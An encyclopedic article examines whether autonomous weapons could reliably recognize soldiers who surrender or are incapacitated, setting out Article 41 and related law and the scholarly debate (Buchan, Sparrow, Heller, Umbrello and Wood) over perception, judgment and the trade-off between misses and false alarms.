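# Whether autonomous weapons can reliably recognize surrender and incapacitation

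## The duty to spare people who are out of the fight, and the weapons in question

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacking a person who has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. For example, a soldier might drop a rifle and raise both hands beneath an armed drone. Someone launched the drone fifteen minutes earlier with a description of the kind of target to attack, and nobody is now flying it or watching through its camera. Governments, lawyers and engineers have argued for about a decade over whether such a weapon could recognize people protected by this rule, how reliable it would have to be, and whether anyone could define the duty precisely enough to test a machine against it.

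The legal term for a person in this position is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, traces the protection to the ideas that killing someone who has left the fight serves no military need and that it offends against humanity. The protection also has a practical purpose, because soldiers who expect to be killed after surrendering fight to the death, which prolongs the war.

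### Article 41 and the rules around it

The main text is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that states added in 1977 to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It forbids attacks on people hors de combat, and it covers anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. Any one of three grounds is enough:

- the person is in the power of the enemy;
- the person clearly expresses an intention to surrender;
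- unconsciousness, wounds or sickness have left the person incapable of self-defence.

In all three situations, the person must be spared only if they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Hostile acts can include sending intelligence to one's own side as well as firing a weapon, so a wounded soldier talking into a radio is a harder case than one lying still.

The grounds for protection leave different evidence for an observer, human or machine. Surrender is a signal that the soldier intends others to see, but on land it has no fixed form. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) quotes a 1987 commentary on the Protocol from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes and interprets this body of law. According to the commentary, a surrendering soldier generally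 lays down their weapons and raises both hands, but one taken by surprise may raise their hands while still carrying weapons. Incapacity may come with no signal. The attacker has to infer that a person is unconscious from a still body, which could also belong to someone hiding, sleeping or dead. Whether somebody is in the enemy's power depends on who controls the surroundings, which a close-up image of that person may not show.

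The article's wording on recognition sets a standard of care that covers both attackers who know a person is out of the fight ("is recognized") and those who, in the circumstances, ought to have noticed ("should be recognized"). If thick smoke completely hides a soldier's raised hands, shooting that soldier may be lawful, but the same shot at thirty metres in clear daylight is not. Readings of the article differ on several points, including how to apply "should" when no human being is looking.

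The duty also has limits. Buchan points out that the rule of surrender forbids direct attack but does not oblige the other side to take prisoners. A drone cannot search a captive or march one to the rear, but it can satisfy this rule by holding fire. An attack on a lawful target nearby may also lawfully injure someone who has surrendered, provided that the expected incidental harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage. The protection from direct attack does, however, continue after capture. A commentary on the corresponding war crime, reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, finds no specific time limit in the prohibition and extends it to prisoners of war.

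States that never joined the Protocol still fall under customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, annexed to a 2005 article on the ICRC's study of custom, gives the matching rule as number 47 and applies it to civil wars as well as wars between states. The rule adds shipwreck to the causes of defencelessness. It covers only people "recognized" as hors de combat and omits "should be recognized", so on its face it is less strict toward inattentive attackers.

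The ban on denying quarter is one of three related rules that come up repeatedly in the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 40 of the Protocol and customary law both forbid ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or conducting hostilities on that basis. The ban concerns how a force has chosen to fight, whereas Article 41 concerns the individual in front of the weapon. A commander could therefore break the ban by sending out many weapons that have no way of sparing anyone, even without wishing any particular surrendering soldier dead.

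Article 57 places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it, which includes checking that the target is not a person protected by Article 41. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations, so an attacker with more means available must do more.

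Perfidy is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting and then betraying their trust in a legal protection. Article 37 gives feigning surrender or incapacitation as examples. Camouflage, decoys and false information remain lawful because they don't invite that trust. The rule matters for recognition because an enemy can fake any sign that a weapon accepts as proof of surrender.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

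Once a human activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is in substance the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. The weapon's sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight or sound, and it attacks when the readings match a target profile, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle.

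Article 36, a British non-profit group that shares its name with the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, described the same chain for human targets in 2019. Sensors acquire data, algorithms compare the data with profiles that somebody encoded beforehand, and actuators apply force, with no person evaluating the data in between. A profile of a human target has to rely on stand-ins such as contours, features and gestures. A profile for "enemy soldier" is a set of measurements that usually go together with being an enemy soldier. When a soldier surrenders by dropping a rifle, many of these measurements can stay the same, including uniform, height, body heat and location.

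This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a victim's presence or contact sets them off. A pressure mine can't recognize surrender at all, because its target profile is just a weight on a plate. It explodes under a soldier walking over to surrender just as it does under one walking over to attack.

States have not agreed on a definition of their own, though the drafts are close. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a Pentagon directive whose wording nearly matches the ICRC's, and notes that the American definitions are based on the human operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A United Nations expert group has been working on its own text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) covers systems that can "identify, select, and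 engage" a target without an operator's intervention, even if a human has set the parameters of the target. The drone in the opening example therefore qualifies, although a person specified what it should look for. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, compares the American, ICRC and UN wordings, all of which focus on selecting and engaging targets. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the UN group spent two years debating whether to include "identify" and gave little attention to what "select" means. The drafts have no treaty force, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that the convention's review conference in November 2026 ended without launching treaty negotiations.

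Unlike most of the armed drones in the news, these weapons select their own targets. With a remotely piloted drone, a human operator watches a video feed and chooses each target, so recognizing a surrender depends on a person looking at a screen. Some drones carry software that locks on to a target after the pilot has picked it and then steers the last stretch alone. By the ICRC's definition, neither this feature by itself nor software that recommends targets to a human who then decides makes a drone an autonomous weapon. The distinction matters legally, but lock-on raises a smaller version of the same problem. A soldier can raise their hands in the seconds between the pilot's choice and the impact, and the attack will go ahead unless the pilot can still break it off.

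### Where the question arises

The problem of recognizing surrender or incapacitation rarely arises for most autonomous weapons in service today. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Incoming missiles and unoccupied radar stations cannot surrender. Many of the weapons are fixed in one place, and in almost all cases a human supervises them in real time and can intervene.

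The ICRC sees a trend toward using autonomous weapons against a wider range of targets and in more situations. These weapons include loitering munitions, which circle an area until something matches their target profile. A human target's legal status can change within seconds, but the user fixes the profile at activation, before knowing who will trigger it, and must allow for everything that person might do before the strike. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of legal violations, and it recommends a treaty ban on those that target people directly.

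Crewed machines fall between people and objects as targets, and the debate tends to overlook them. Article 36 notes, citing the ICRC, that weapons built for use against objects can kill the people inside them. A warship, for example, is an established target that may have hundreds of people aboard. The ICRC regards such targets as lower-risk for autonomous attack because their status as military objects is very stable, but a warship's crew can still surrender. Buchan records that the traditional sign of surrender in naval war is to lower the flag. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that a tank commander might signal surrender by turning the main gun away and having the crew climb out. A target profile consisting of a hull's outline and radar return would not capture either act. A rule that confined autonomous weapons to military objects would therefore greatly reduce the recognition problem but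 not remove it.

### Perceiving, judging, and who owes the duty

Arguments about these weapons often conflate three separate questions: whether a machine can perceive signs of surrender or injury, whether it can judge what those signs mean, and whether the law requires the weapon itself to do either.

Perception depends on sensors and software. Engineers can measure whether, at a given distance and in a given light, a system detects raised arms, a rifle on the ground or signs of breathing. The results will vary with the camera, the weather and the training data.

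Judgement is harder to define. The ICRC gives the example of two soldiers, one laying down a weapon and raising both hands, the other about to shoulder a weapon and attack. Their movements could look alike in sensor data. Even a clearly visible sign may have no agreed meaning. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably assess the context, and Article 36 calls it highly questionable whether anyone could adequately encode a concept like hors de combat in an algorithm. Both positions are based on what the legal concept requires. Neither document reports a test of a machine, so neither shows how often a particular system would go wrong or whether it would do worse than a frightened young soldier.

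Article 41 does not specify who must recognize that a person is out of the fight. According to the ICRC, the obligations rest on human commanders and combatants, who cannot transfer them to a machine. When they activate a weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period of use. On that view, recognition by the weapon is at most one way to meet the obligations. A commander might meet them in other ways, for instance by confining the weapon to a place without people or by keeping a supervisor who can call off a strike. But where soldiers may surrender inside the area and no human will see them do it, only the weapon could hold fire, so whether anyone may lawfully activate it depends on its ability to recognize surrender.

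Whether a system can detect a gesture, whether it can recognize surrender and whether its use is lawful are questions that can have different answers. A system might detect raised arms almost perfectly and still mistake a soldier who is stretching, signalling to comrades or lifting a launcher for one who is surrendering. A system that cannot recognize surrender at all might still be lawful to use against missiles over open sea.

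### Misses and false alarms

A recognition system can err in two directions. A miss is an error in which the system treats a person who is hors de combat as a lawful target. A false alarm is an error in which it treats a person who is still fighting as hors de combat. (Engineers who build target detectors often use the words the other way round, since what they want to detect is the target.)

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between attacking a protected person and sparing someone who is still fighting. Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are hors de combat and therefore protected by law. A system that never recognizes anyone as protected classifies 980 soldiers correctly and is 98% accurate, but it attacks all 20 protected soldiers. A second system that recognizes 18 of the 20 but wrongly spares 49 of the 980 who are still fighting is only 94.9% accurate,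 but it attacks two protected soldiers.

Designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If the weapon holds fire on weaker evidence of surrender, misses fall and false alarms rise. Armies have reason to resist this change, because a fighter whom the weapon wrongly spares may go on to kill someone, and an enemy who learns which signs of surrender the system accepts can cause false alarms on purpose. Sparing a soldier who is still fighting does not breach Article 41, however serious the consequences. A miss can breach it only if the attacker recognized, or should have recognized, that the person was out of the fight. Counting misses in a trial is therefore only part of a legal assessment. Someone must also decide, for each miss, what an attacker in those circumstances should have recognized.

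## What the law leaves open about surrender and incapacity

The treaty text alone gives an engineer almost no guidance on how to build a system that recognizes surrender. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" but does not specify which acts count. Buchan found the same gap in most of the manuals that states write for their own troops. Governments have had to take a position in few reported cases, so any account of the rule relies partly on inference.

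Buchan's test for surrender has three parts. The person must perform a positive act that clearly shows they no longer intend to take part in the fighting. It must be reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the other side to discern that act. The person must also submit unconditionally to the other side's authority. A camera might capture the positive act in a single frame, but the second requirement depends on the observer and the third on what the person does next.

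### When an expression of surrender is clear

A person who wants to surrender must make that clear. The attacker has no duty to invite a surrender first, even if the enemy is badly outgunned. An exception covers people who parachute from an aircraft in distress: nobody may attack them on the way down, and once they land in enemy territory they must get a chance to surrender unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. Human rights law may set a stricter standard in civil wars. Some commentators hold that a state in control of the situation must try to detain fighters before using force, but tribunals have contradicted one another on this. In an ordinary battle between armies, an autonomous weapon would not have to give a warning.

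Manuals agree most widely on laying down weapons and raising the hands as signs of surrender, but less on whether a soldier has to do both. The French manual that Buchan quotes lists raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag as alternatives, whereas the ICRC, in its commentary, generally expects the first two together. A soldier still holding a rifle may therefore be surrendering, and one who has put it down may only be digging, eating or dressing a wound. The white flag is harder to interpret. According to the British manual, its only legal meaning is a wish to communicate, but in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during an action. A detector that found the flag would still have to work out who was holding it and on whose behalf.

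Retreat does not legally count as surrender. In 1991, American forces drew criticism for continuing to attack Iraqi troops who were plainly retreating near the Kuwaiti border. The Pentagon responded by citing the Chosin Reservoir in Korea in 1950, where heavily outnumbered American and British troops defeated two Chinese armies while retreating. The ICRC also accepts that the law allows attacks on retreating forces. A sensor can measure movement away from the attacker relatively easily, but that movement does not give troops legal protection from attack.

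Only people who take a direct part in hostilities can surrender, because attacks on other civilians are already unlawful. This simplifies one thing, since a weapon that held fire on everyone with raised hands would not first need to determine whether each was a soldier.

### What the attacker has to notice

In Buchan's view, an attacker should have noticed a surrender if a reasonable combatant in the same circumstances would have. A soldier who engages an enemy at speed and at night may not be able to identify an offer of surrender. But a commander who has the enemy pinned down at a distance may have to check for one through night-vision goggles or good binoculars, if they are readily available and using them would not compromise the military objective.

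The Pentagon applied a similar standard to an incident in the 1991 Gulf War, when American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences, then turned and filled in the trenches, burying Iraqi soldiers who had tried to surrender. Its report argued that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that the enemy will not see the surrender or will be unable to halt an assault already under way.

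All of these examples assume a human observer, who can be more or less careful. When an autonomous weapon attacks, "the circumstances" include the sensors someone chose to fit. If the duty depends on what those sensors could resolve, fitting a cheaper, lower-resolution camera would weaken it. If it depends on what an attentive soldier would have seen from the same distance, a weapon with poor optics could put its user in breach even in broad daylight. The texts that Buchan surveys do not settle which standard applies. The binoculars example suggests that attackers must use the equipment they have, but it does not go as far as requiring them to buy better equipment.

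Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, point out that the Protocol treats an attack on a person hors de combat as a war crime only if the attacker knew of that status. An attacker who should have known but did not has breached Article 41 without committing that crime. A weapon's classification of a person is not knowledge in any ordinary legal sense, so a prosecutor would presumably have to show what the commander or supervisor knew.

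### When protection begins and ends

Buchan describes surrender as an offer that the other side must accept if it is valid and they can discern it. The person is then protected only as long as they keep submitting. Jasutis and colleagues divide surrender into attempted, processing and completed phases, each with its own limits on the use of force.

Buchan reads state practice as supporting a broad idea of what counts as a hostile act. Someone who surrenders and then ignores an order to kneel, keep quiet or stand still can lose protection, provided the order was reasonable and would not have put them in danger. The head of the British army's legal service took this view during the Falklands War of 1982. If some Argentine soldiers surrendered while others kept firing, British troops could stay in cover and demand that the surrendering soldiers come forward. If those soldiers refused, their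 surrender would no longer count, unless obeying would have meant walking into crossfire.

Destroying equipment to keep it from the enemy is also a hostile act. Suppose a soldier raises both hands, then picks up a radio and smashes it. An image classifier might classify this as further disarmament, but under the American manual it can end the soldier's protection. Smashing the radio before surrendering would not have affected the soldier's right to surrender later. A recognizer would therefore have to record the order of events and track one person through smoke, behind walls and among others in the same uniform.

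An autonomous weapon that gives no orders cannot test whether someone is complying. It could only check that the person had not done anything hostile. That may be enough for holding fire, but it is a weaker form of submission than human captors can demand.

### Surrendering to a machine that cannot take prisoners

Lawyers were arguing about surrender to aircraft before armed drones made the problem common. In American military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two insurgents had left their truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft and that the men were still valid targets. The crew killed both. Buchan agrees with the scholar Adam Roberts, who called this advice "dogmatic and wrong" and held that troops can surrender to aircraft if they do it clearly and unequivocally.

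In the textbook *Military Ethics* (2013), the ethicist Stephen Coleman takes a view closer to the military lawyer's. As Sparrow (2015) presents it in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Coleman holds that people can surrender only to a unit able to accept the surrender and take effective control of them. On that view, it would probably be impossible to surrender to an autonomous weapon, so the weapon would not need to recognize surrender.

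Sparrow argues that being unable to take prisoners does not remove the need to recognize people who are trying to surrender. Even if Coleman were right that it does, Sparrow argues, that would rule out using such weapons on a "long leash", meaning that they travel or loiter for a long time before striking, or have wide freedom in choosing what to strike. The person launching one would know, or ought to know, that enemies who wanted to surrender might have no way to do it, so launching it would come close to denial of quarter.

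How close the use of a weapon that cannot respond to surrender comes to denying quarter depends on what the ban requires, which Sparrow leaves open. The ban could require armies to safeguard the opportunity to surrender, or it could only forbid them to deny it deliberately and absolutely. A commander who uses the weapon but regrets its limitations breaches the ban on the first reading, but perhaps not on the second. Coleman's observation that attackers need not offer an opportunity to surrender counts somewhat against the first reading, though failing to invite a surrender is different from sending a weapon that cannot respond to one. Sparrow is a philosopher and leaves the legal questions to lawyers, so the argument shows a moral problem more firmly than a legal breach.

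The law requires that accepting a surrender be feasible. Two American military lawyers discuss this requirement in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), published in Articles of War by the Lieber Institute at West Point. On one view, aircraft can never meet it because their crews cannot take custody of anyone on the ground. The lawyers prefer the predominant view, that feasibility should be decided case by case.

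Two lawyers take as their example a Ukrainian scheme in which Russian soldiers arrange to surrender to a remotely piloted drone and follow it to Ukrainian troops. They compare the drone's operator to a lone infantry soldier sent to fetch a group of prisoners. The operator can see the raised hands, acknowledge them by moving the drone up and down, and lead the soldiers. In their view, this gives the operator "constructive" control, which is enough to complete the surrender before anyone on the ground touches the prisoner. The drone doesn't have to carry weapons, since soldiers can also surrender to an unarmed medic. If drones lacked these abilities, the surrender would stay pending until the soldier reached Ukrainian ground troops.

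This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to an autonomous weapon, because it relies on a human to confirm the surrender, answer it and direct the soldier. A loitering munition with no operator and no means of signalling offers much less control. Still, the rule obliges the attacker only to hold fire, not to take prisoners, which weakens the case for an exemption. If surrender did require some form of control, soldiers could never surrender to such a weapon, and its user would have to answer Sparrow's charge about denying quarter.

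Nobody has settled what happens afterwards if no human captor arrives. According to a legal commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, the protection is meant to cover the period before a soldier gains the more secure status of a prisoner of war. With a distant autonomous weapon, that period might never end. Sparrow suggests that the soldiers would be entitled to take up arms again after a "reasonable period", but does not say how long that is. A weapon that kept a record of whom it had spared would need a rule for when that record expires.

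### Why a wound alone does not protect

A wounded soldier may still be a lawful target. *Down Is Not Always Out* (2021), written by an American army lawyer for Articles of War, sets out a test that closely follows Article 41. The test is whether the wound has left the person incapable of self-defence. The attacker judges this as a reasonable person acting in good faith would, on the information available at that moment.

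The American manual instead sets the threshold at being "wholly disabled from fighting". In *Hors De Combat* (Articles of War, 2024), an Air Force lawyer who teaches the subject objects to that wording. Read literally, it would leave someone open to attack for as long as they could throw a punch. The lawyer wants the manual to adopt Article 41's phrase, "incapable of defending himself", which can cover practical as well as physical inability. A soldier pressing both hands to a serious leg wound may be practically defenceless while still able to reach a rifle.

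The same article describes a classroom exercise with military lawyers. A soldier is shot in the thigh, drops the weapon, reaches for a first aid kit and screams for a medic. Most of the class says an enemy soldier in this position is still a lawful target because the weapon is close by, but that an American soldier is out of the fight. This is a teacher's account without numbers or experimental controls, but the direction of the bias is clear. If such a class labeled images to train a recognizer, the same wound could get different labels depending on the uniform.

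Small changes to the wounded soldier's behaviour show how much a recognizer would have to infer:

- **Still holding a weapon.** The 2024 article counts this as a sign that the soldier remains in the fight. It cannot be decisive, because an unconscious soldier may still have a hand closed around a rifle and Article 41 protects the unconscious.
- **Crawling away.** Attempting to escape ends the protection, yet the treaty does not define escape for someone whom nobody has captured. The soldier might be withdrawing to fight again, or dragging themselves toward a medic. Being able to move is not disqualifying in itself on the 2024 article's reading, whereas on the strict "wholly disabled" reading it could be. Crawling toward a rifle would be much easier to judge.
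- **Using a radio.** Directing fire or troop movements keeps the soldier in the fight, and other contact with one's own side can also count as a hostile act. But the soldier in the classroom case also called for a medic, and the Air Force lawyer still considered that soldier protected. A camera could see the radio without revealing which kind of call it was.
- **Lying still.** According to the 2021 article, stillness alone is not enough, because fighters sometimes play dead. Visible wounds probably don't suffice either unless they make the person's condition obvious. The article's clear examples are extreme: decapitation, or so much pooled blood that the injury must be fatal.
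- **Asleep.** A healthy soldier asleep in barracks is a lawful target, as Umbrello and Wood note, while one knocked unconscious in battle is protected. Both are equally unable to fight back at that moment. The difference lies in how they came to be unconscious, and the sensor may have arrived too late to observe that.

The two Articles of War pieces also start from opposite presumptions. The 2021 article treats an enemy soldier as a lawful target until the attacker is reasonably certain that the soldier is out of the fight. The 2024 article proposes presuming that clearly wounded people are protected, much as the law already presumes that civilians are. A weapon's designer would have to choose between these presumptions when setting the recognition threshold. The 2021 presumption produces more misses, in which the weapon attacks someone who is out of the fight, and the 2024 proposal produces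 more false alarms, in which it spares someone who is still fighting. Although its presumption protects the wounded less, the 2021 article still considers routine "death checks", in which soldiers shoot everyone lying on the ground, unlawful because the attacker must have a good-faith belief about the specific person. A weapon whose target profile included any prone enemy, regardless of condition, would raise the same objection.

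States also disagree about whether harm to incapacitated soldiers near a target counts in judging whether an attack is excessive. Suppose a wounded soldier lies in a bunker from which others are still firing. American practice forbids aiming at the wounded soldier and requires feasible precautions to spare them, but does not count harm to them in that judgment. Australian practice counts it as it would count harm to civilians. A weapon used under Australian rules would therefore need to find and count incapacitated people near its target, as well as avoid choosing them as targets.

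### Soldiers who are powerless against the machine

Article 41 also protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". The usual example is a prisoner, but Buchan accepts that people can be so completely in the enemy's power that they no longer pose a military threat, even without being physically captured. Umbrello and Wood go much further, arguing that superior weapons can put people in the enemy's power before any surrender, and that autonomous weapons will do this increasingly often.

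In Umbrello and Wood's main example, set in the Gulf War, a column of Coalition tanks far from any friendly infantry or civilians meets an Iraqi platoon on foot. Through their sights, the tank crews see rifles, which cannot hurt a tank, and no radio to report the tanks' position. The crews could drive on, disarm the Iraqis, capture them or kill them, all at no risk. Umbrello and Wood argue that the Iraqis, though healthy, armed and not surrendering, are out of combat with respect to these tanks. The crews would not have to capture them, but could not simply open fire. If the crews ordered them to throw down their rifles, the Iraqis would have to obey or lose the protection.

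Umbrello and Wood then add Coalition infantry walking beside the tanks. The Iraqis are now even more outmatched, but they can kill someone, so they are lawful targets. The authors use this variant to distinguish being defenceless from being powerless. Soldiers under an air strike are often defenceless, and armies attack them lawfully all the time. In Umbrello and Wood's reading, soldiers are protected only once they can neither defend themselves nor harm their enemy.

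They apply the example to an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to kill an insurgent leader. The drone passes over a heavily armed company, isolated in the hills, with no weapon that can reach it. Those fighters are arguably hors de combat, but they are not if the drone is escorting a team of Navy SEALs past the same hills. The bodies, rifles and posture in the image are identical in both cases, so the weapon would need information about its own vulnerability, its mission and the position of friendly troops to tell them apart.

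An obvious objection is that armies may attack a train carrying tanks far behind the front, although its crews cannot harm anyone at the time. Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct response, but point out that the law is already inconsistent about sleeping and unconscious soldiers. They argue more narrowly that the crews should count as out of combat if every bridge between the train and the front is down and will stay down.

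State practice on retreat is harder to reconcile with the theory. The Pentagon defended attacks on retreating Iraqis on the grounds that a force that poses little threat now may recover and fight later. The platoon facing the tanks could likewise ambush a supply truck the next day. Umbrello and Wood allow in an appendix that people able to harm others may count as being in combat, which seems to undercut the Reaper example unless the company in the hills is isolated from everyone. Buchan's concession about people utterly in the enemy's power also appears alongside the statement that attackers need not invite even a hopelessly outgunned enemy to surrender.

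The broad version therefore looks like a minority reading with little support in what states do. Its authors also qualify it. They say the tank argument fails if the crews have any real doubt that the Iraqis are powerless, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree even when the crews have no such doubt. These objections do not undermine their narrower claim that whether someone is in another's power depends on the capabilities of both sides. They suggest that in a city like Mosul, fighters might be lawful targets during the assault and arguably in the attacker's power once it holds the area, with the boundary moving from district to district each day. They conclude that no fixed set of criteria could work for all weapons or situations, and that commanders must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules as circumstances change.

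### The facts a recognizer would need

In the table, "visible" means a suitable sensor with a clear view could observe the fact, and "inferred" means a person or machine must conclude it from other evidence. "Disputed" means there is disagreement or uncertainty about what the law requires, which better sensors would not resolve.

| Fact | Status | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where both hands are | Visible | One hidden hand may hold a weapon |
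| Whether a weapon is held, dropped or within reach | Visible | An armed person may be protected and an unarmed one may not be |
| Whether someone is showing a white flag | Visible; meaning disputed | It may be a request to talk |
| Whether the person intends to stop fighting | Inferred | The outward act may be ambiguous or false |
| Whether the person is wounded | Visible or inferred | Clothing, distance or posture may hide the wound |
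| Whether the wound prevents self-defence | Inferred; threshold disputed | "Wholly disabled" is stricter than "incapable of defending himself" |
| Whether a motionless person is unconscious, and why | Inferred | Sleep does not protect, but unconsciousness from a wound does |
| Whether movement is an attempt to escape | Inferred; boundary disputed | The person may be seeking treatment or obeying an order |
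| Whether a radio call is hostile | Inferred | The content matters, and a camera cannot supply it |
| Whether the same person has kept submitting | Inferred | This requires continuous tracking and knowledge of any orders |
| Whether the attacker should have noticed | Inferred; standard disputed | The standard could be the weapon's sensors or a careful soldier's eyes |
| Whether anyone can accept the surrender | Inferred; relevance disputed | Holding fire may or may not be enough |
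| Whether the person is powerless against the attacker | Inferred; relevance disputed | The answer depends on both sides' capabilities and on how far ahead one looks |

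## Arguments over whether a machine could recognize surrender in principle

Recognizing surrender requires inferring many facts, and the hardest to infer seem to be about the soldier's state of mind. Some critics of autonomous weapons conclude that only a human being can do it. Sparrow, who set out the most detailed case for doubt in 2015, conceded that if people can recognize surrender, then in theory a sophisticated enough machine could too, but argued that it would be very hard, perhaps for several decades. The dispute is therefore mostly about what kind of task recognition is, and so how much a machine would improve with better cameras and software.

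### Sparrow's three intentions

Sparrow starts with perception, arguing that finding enemy soldiers may be fairly easy but recognizing their surrender is much harder. To find soldiers, a weapon could classify a human-sized heat signature as a soldier if it was within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To tell when those soldiers have left cover, dropped their weapons and raised their hands, the machine has to work out what people are doing as well as what they are. Under the heat-and-radar rule, a soldier who had just dropped a rifle would still count as a target if the rifle lay within half a metre.

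Sparrow also wrote in 2015 that no computer vision system could reliably recognize objects in real time while moving through varied surroundings in natural light. That described the technology of the time, but machine vision has improved greatly since, and testing is needed to establish how well it can now recognize posture. Sparrow's other argument doesn't depend on how well machine vision works.

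The actions that signal surrender vary between countries and between kinds of military unit, and two armies may hold different ideas about which ones count. Sparrow concludes that recognizing surrender comes down to recognizing intentions, of which there are three:

- The soldier intends to stop fighting and to come under the enemy's control. Someone who stops shooting because a rifle has jammed has no such intention, and neither does someone who drops the rifle to run away faster.
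- The soldier intends other people to perceive this. Suppose a soldier has decided to give up and sits in a cellar waiting for the battle to pass. The will to fight has gone, but the soldier has not signalled anything to anyone.
- The soldier intends to make the signal so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. Suppose one soldier waves a handkerchief from a dark window, hoping somebody will notice, while another walks into an open street at noon with both hands up. Both want the enemy to see them, but only the soldier in the street is leaving the enemy no excuse.

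Sparrow includes the last intention because surrender is partly what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a performative, an act that people carry out by declaring it, as when someone says "I resign". Under the right conditions, most obviously that the soldier really means to stop fighting, a soldier who indicates surrender has surrendered and immediately stops being a lawful target. In Sparrow's view, a gesture can only have that effect if the person making it intends it to. Humans are good at reading such intentions because primates evolved under strong pressure to guess what others were thinking and about to do. Sparrow expected it to be extremely hard for a machine to come close to this ability. The machine would also have to tell real intentions from feigned ones, which Sparrow considered harder than recognizing the signal.

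### Whether a machine would need emotions

Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they would inherently lack human qualities that act as checks on killing civilians. Its report, *Losing Humanity*, makes a similar argument about recognition. According to the report, a soldier has to assess people's intentions to know whom to attack, one way to do so is to understand their emotional state, and only a soldier with emotions can do that. In the report's example, a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human would recognize her fear and their game, whereas a machine might register only a person running toward it and two armed individuals. The report also states that identifying whether a soldier is hors de combat "demands human judgment". The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller quotes the main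 passages in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a long reply to the critics of these weapons.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for surrender. Terrified people freeze, obey slowly and keep hold of things they meant to drop. A human captor who has been afraid may understand the hesitation, while a machine might classify it as defiance.

But it doesn't follow that only a being with emotions can recognize them. A calm doctor can see that a patient is panicking, and software could learn which faces and movements go with fear without feeling any. The report calls emotional understanding "one way" to determine intention, which leaves room for others. Its concern about compassion is a separate matter, because an angry soldier may recognize a surrender and shoot anyway. Compassion might prevent that killing, but it has little bearing on whether a machine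 could recognize the surrender.

### Hidden intentions and public signs

Heller's main reply is that an attacker never has to know what the surrendering soldier thinks. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and Heller reads this to mean that protection depends on the expression. A soldier who has privately decided to stop fighting but gives no sign of it remains a lawful target. Dropping a rifle and raising both hands gives a soldier protection even if the opposing troops suspect a trick, and that protection lasts until some act, such as picking the rifle up again, shows that the soldier is not surrendering. Heller quotes a 2014 article in which Marco Sassóli, another international lawyer, likewise argues that what matters is whether the person indicates a willingness to surrender and the attacker becomes aware of it.

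The ICRC's 1987 commentary describes the usual signs of surrender on land, at sea and in the air, where aircrew waggle their wings and, if they can, open the cockpit. Heller treats these signs as a limited set of behaviours and concludes that recognizing surrender is an object-recognition task. On that view, it would resemble recognizing a uniform, which even critics generally accept machines can do.

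The philosopher Nathan Wood argues similarly in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that surrendering soldiers are responsible for making their intentions clear, and that the other side does not have to work out secret ones. Wood also explains that public signs can carry so much weight because the recognized gestures come with acts that remove the soldier's ability to do harm. Raised, empty hands signal surrender and also make it hard to shoot. A soldier who shouts "I surrender" while still firing is not protected. On this account, a recognizer has to detect a physical change as well as a signal.

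Wood adds that machines can reliably recognize these patterns and that some existing weapons already do. The evidence for this is thin. In a note, Wood refers to South Korean point-defence systems that "are claimed" to recognize several signs of surrender, citing two pieces from 2015, one of them a BBC article. Heller makes the same point about raised hands, citing an earlier article by Wood. Neither Wood nor Heller gives an error rate.

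### Does recognition require understanding a mind?

One way to test Heller's reply is to take each of Sparrow's intentions and ask whether a lawful attacker would need to detect it.

A soldier's intention to stop fighting is mostly irrelevant to recognizing surrender. If Heller is right, the attacker must spare even a soldier who is only pretending to surrender, for as long as the pretence holds. Sparrow thinks an attack can be legitimate when it is reasonable to conclude that the surrender is false, but an attacker could reach that conclusion only from something observable, such as past conduct or a hand moving toward a weapon.

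Article 41 forbids attacking a person whose surrender the attacker should, in the circumstances, have recognized. Whether the attacker should have recognized it depends on how clear and visible the act was, not on whether the person meant to signal to that attacker. A soldier who walks toward enemy infantry with both hands up, unaware of a drone overhead, can therefore be protected from attack by the drone's user too.

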